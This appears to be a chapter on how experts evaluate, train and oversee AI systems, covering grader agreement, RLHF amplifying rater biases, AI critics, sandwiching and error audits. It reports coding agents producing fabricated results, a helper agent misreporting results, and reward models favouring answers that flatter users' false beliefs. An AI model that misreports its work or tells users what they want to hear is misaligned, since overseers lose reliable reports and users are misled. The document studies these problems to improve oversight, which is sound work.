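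To test the grader, OpenAI compared its verdicts with the physicians' verdicts on 34 widely used criteria. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two scores. Simple agreement would have been misleading, because a grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

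GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI answers to medical questions, got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that physicians score 0.672 when compared with one another in the same way. The model therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves, which supports using it as a cheap substitute for one more physician. But if most physicians miss a flaw, the model can miss it too and still agree with them.

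*MeditronFO* also found that a different grading model was stricter than GPT-4.1 on some kinds of criteria but not on others, so no single adjustment could make their scores comparable. The correction for imperfect raters has the same limit, so a study that mixes kinds of work may need separate values of s and b for each kind.

Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test designers can therefore prevent some disagreement by giving raters the missing facts, such as the patient's age or country.

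In 2026 OpenAI included a human baseline in HealthBench Professional, a harder test for clinical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. In July OpenAI reported 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. About a third of the examples came from doctors who had tried to find the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for AI. But a long list of criteria can reward long answers, and a busy doctor may leave out points she thinks the reader already knows.

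Direct comparison by experts is a useful check on workers' quality judgments. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers by models and by physicians who had worked without AI. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it judged, including accuracy and completeness. OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each answer. If it did, knowing that an answer came from a model would probably have lowered the rating, though physicians who work with OpenAI might lean the other way.

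### Researchers judge AI answers to their own questions

Few people know enough to judge an answer to an open-ended research question, and those who do may have competing work of their own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose such reviewers anyway for their expertise. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

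Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the paper. Each had spent months on his own answer to the same question, and both were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues say reviewers might prefer their own approach. They also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, so a failure by the agents suited their views.

Several details make bias an unlikely explanation for scores this low. The reviewers praised the agents' literature searches and engineering and said that their first ideas resembled the authors' own. They also gave specific reasons for rejecting the papers, such as that one agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper made the same objection. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which anyone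 can check. However, the AI reviewer never recommended accepting any draft, so its agreement would be stronger evidence if it had also accepted a good paper.

The reviewers needed the same check, but nobody gave them a human paper on the same question to grade, so we don't know how often they accept good work. A follow-up could send both the agent's paper and the original to outside specialists, with author names removed. Even with a perfect review, two questions are too few to show much about how often agents fail, and later models may do better.

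Ordinary blind peer review would have hidden the source better, but it is a poor measure in other ways. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at the same conference judged the same papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by another. Developers can also submit many AI papers and report only the ones that were accepted. If reviewers accept 10% of bad papers, someone who submits 20 bad ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

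Reviewers who see only a paper can also miss invented results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a study that found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks done by coding agents. Kirgis's team also read the agents' code and logs and found five cases where a helper agent had misreported results, all of which the main agent had caught before the final draft.

*Into the Unknown* has the expert who posed the research question specify criteria for a good answer, which are then broken into narrow questions for grading. Once the criteria are set, she can't make them stricter for a paper she dislikes. But if she bases them on her own solution, a better answer that uses a different approach may not meet them.

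## Using expert judgment to train and oversee AI systems

The drug company could use its translators' ratings to train a better translation model as well as to test the current one. In this kind of training, a reward model learns from the ratings and the AI then learns from the reward model, so the AI can pick up tastes the raters share, even if nobody meant to teach them.

### How a shared preference becomes a reward

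Raters usually see two outputs and choose the better one. Developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving for the difference in scores gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose translators compare many pairs of equally accurate Somali leaflets, where one leaflet in each pair is formal and the other is plain. If they choose the formal one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

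Training the AI on these scores makes the preference stronger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an ideal case in which training multiplies the odds of one output over another by e^(β × score difference), where β measures how hard the developers push for reward. With a β of 5, an AI that wrote formally half the time before training would do so 88% of the time afterward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a smaller bias, which moves raters' preference from 50% to 53%. This gives a score difference of 0.12, and with the same β the AI would use the favored style 65% of the time.

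The reward for style can also outweigh the reward for accuracy. Suppose the translators are so hurried that they choose a leaflet with the right dose over one in the same style with the wrong dose only 55% of the time. Getting the dose right then adds 0.20 to the reward, about half of what formality adds. If the two rewards are summed, a formal leaflet with the wrong dose scores about 0.2 higher than a plain one with the right dose.

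Random mistakes do less harm than the translators' taste for formality. If translators press the wrong button on 10% of comparisons, a leaflet that should win 80% of the time wins 74% of the time. The score difference shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 but still favors the better leaflet. More ratings also reduce chance variation, but even ten thousand more comparisons would only measure the taste for formality more precisely.

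Inconsistent ratings aren't always random, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two sets of training data. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may drift together towards soothing answers. Their numbers are illustrative.

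Shapira and colleagues measured reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user. They added a user's wrong belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When a reward model then picked the best of several new answers, having more answers to choose from made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The researchers propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. This requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief.

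A shared preference for style may be easier to remove when the judgments are collected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists longer answers and fluent wrong ones among the things raters tend to overrate, and suggests controlling for length and scoring style separately. The company could likewise ask translators to compare only leaflets written in the same style.

### When the system is better than its judges

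Ratings can also mislead when the AI knows more than the experts. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers at first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the experts who supplied those problems had made subtle errors in their own solutions. The errors came to light when the researchers consulted the experts, and Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case. The grading compared numbers, so dislike of the AI's style can't explain the mistakes.

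In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists classified 308 apparent errors by models on six physics tests. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were real errors by the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On four of the tests, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, where a faulty official answer is especially likely. On those tests, they didn't look for wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

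An expert's corrections can become less reliable as the AI improves, even if her own skill doesn't change. Suppose she is right on 95% of problems, and that she and the AI make mistakes independently and never make the same one. An AI that is right 60% of the time will disagree with her on 43 problems in 100 and be right on 3 of them. If a later AI is right 98% of the time, they will disagree on only about 7, and the AI will be right on about 5. When she says an answer is wrong, she is therefore mistaken 7% of the time with the first AI and 71% of the time with the second. If developers trained the second AI on her verdicts without checking them, most of those verdicts would teach it to abandon correct answers.

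A developer can record a correction at once if another qualified person can see the fault, such as "every day" in place of "every week". The developer should recheck the correction if the AI reaches the same answer on several separate attempts, if the expert can't find a faulty step in the AI's reasoning, or if the official answer rests on one person's work. Agreement among several AIs is also a reason to recheck, but it doesn't prove the AIs right. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test that uses unsolved problems, warns that evaluators may share errors and recommends formal proofs and repeated calculations as further support.

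The person rechecking shouldn't know which answer came from the AI. They should also recheck a sample of the answers marked right, because rechecking only the ones marked wrong can raise the AI's score but never lower it.

Experts may be slow to defer to a more accurate system. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience judged whether a tutor had praised a student correctly. The experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions from an AI. Those without experience followed its advice more consistently and became more accurate, though people working with the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone.

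### Experts who work with an AI critic

If experts miss flaws in an AI's work, another AI can point out possible ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's test of this idea. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of such code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors typically had five years' experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. It also raised more trivial points and imaginary bugs. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working unaided.

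By 2026, AI critics were competitive with expert reviewers of scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
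|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

About 26% of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. But an editor who used GPT-5.2 would have to discard about 14 of every 100 criticisms, compared with 8 from the best human reviewer. Adding a second AI helps less than adding a second person, because two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of comparisons and two humans in 3%.

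Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. Omissions are also dangerous latent defects in translated leaflets, so an AI critic that has the English original should compare the translation with it line by line to find anything missing.

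*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted false alarms, which Litvak didn't, by running AI reviewers on papers without planted errors. On astrophysics papers, a panel judged fewer than 9% of the objections clearly false for every system except two with openly available weights. On machine-learning papers, the rate was between 11.5% and 22.7% for three of the nine systems.

How an AI presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people and an AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The people were recruited from an online platform and were not professional fact-checkers. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, while the AI was right 87.7% of the time. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. When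 they gave people the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about and took the majority verdict, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

Showing raters the AI's verdict together with its reasoning made them follow the verdict too often when it was wrong, a case of automation bias. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

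To learn whether such help could work where no expert is available, researchers first try it where experts know the answers. Non-experts answer hard questions with a model's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. Researchers call this method sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone.

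In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed those results and found that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy won't work once the model can answer every question they can. In a new experiment, 192 people questioned a model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when its own answer was wrong, though not overall. Tests of assisted non-experts should therefore compare them with a group that simply accepts the model's answer, to show whether their oversight improves accuracy.

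### Complaints about systems in use

The people who work with a system see far more of its output than any test covers. Their complaints can reveal faults early, but only some kinds. Hospital staff could have reported the Epic Sepsis Model's many false alarms, but not the sepsis cases it missed, because those produced no alert. To find missed cases, a hospital has to start with the patients who turned out to have sepsis and check whether the model had produced an alert for them.

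A hospital that uses machine translation for its discharge instructions could combine a reporting channel with an audit. The reporting form should save the original text, the translation and the software version, and ask what is wrong and whether a patient has already received the translation. Recording the version lets the hospital set aside complaints that no longer apply after an update.

The hospital then has to decide which reports to handle first. A report of a wrong dose is serious and easy to check, so a second translator should look at it the same day. If a nurse reports that patients seem to misunderstand a warning, the possible harm is just as serious but takes longer to confirm, so the hospital might also call each family while it investigates. It can collect complaints about clumsy phrasing and review them monthly. Reports that are minor and hard to check may deserve attention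 only if several people make the same one independently.

The number of reports doesn't show how common errors are. Suppose a hospital issues 10,000 translated sheets a year, 300 of them with a serious error, and staff report 20 of those. An audit of 400 randomly chosen sheets, including ones nobody complained about, would find about 12 with serious errors, or 3%. That suggests about 300 in the whole year, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 520. The audit would show that staff had reported only a small fraction of the errors.

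An audit aimed at suspicious work finds more errors for the same effort. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT examine ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique confirmed a serious one in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. Part of the difference may be because the critiques swayed the reviewers. The hospital could use the random sample to estimate the error rate and the AI critic to find more errors to fix.

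Auditors also need a limited task. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who were supposed to oversee an AI that graded tests began by grading every test themselves. They later found it more manageable to check only some, such as those where the AI's marks would make a student fail.

People who notice a fault don't always act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but they changed their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

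Fear can keep people silent too, especially if complaining takes up their time or loses them work. The hospital should pay translators for the time they spend on reports and keep their names from the vendor and from the manager who bought the software. One person should still know who they are, because full anonymity would prevent follow-up questions. The hospital shouldn't punish an honest report that turns out to be wrong, or staff will report only what they can already prove. It can still record how often each person's reports turn out to be right and use that to decide what to check first. It also shouldn't treat a ward as bad because it has many reports, since staff on wards with few reports may not be looking for problems.

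### Who decides what is good enough

Experts are the right people to judge whether a leaflet has a flaw and how it could harm a patient, but they have no special authority over how much the company should spend to avoid it. Suppose machine translation alone costs $30 a leaflet and gives a wrong dose in 30 leaflets out of 1,000. Adding a translator's check raises the cost to $200 a leaflet and reduces the number of faulty leaflets to 5. The company would pay an extra $6,800 for each faulty leaflet it prevented. A translator and a pharmacist can estimate the error rates and explain the danger, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether $6,800 is too much.

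The buyer can reasonably make that choice alone when it bears the consequences, as with a clumsy advertising slogan. But when the company saves money on the leaflet, patients suffer the overdoses, so they should have a say, and a regulator may need to set a minimum standard that applies whatever the discount. Patients may also accept a risk that an expert would reject, for example to get a translation sooner.

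The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because judging how serious a flaw is involves values as well as knowledge. When two scientists in Kim's study judged the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. A pharmacist can say that a mistranslated line will make patients drowsy, but a patient who drives for a living knows better how serious drowsiness would be for her. Users' answers also need checking. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer questions about values without having a settled view, so the company could ask the same patients again in different words and give less weight to answers that change.

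Training data often mixes the two kinds of judgment. A translator who answers "Which leaflet is better?" has to find the errors and decide how much accuracy matters compared with style. In the earlier example, hurried translators gave a correct dose a reward of only 0.20, though none would have said that getting the dose right was half as important as formality. If translators mark errors separately, the developer can set the penalty for a wrong dose directly, with advice from patients and pharmacists, and make it too large for better style to offset.
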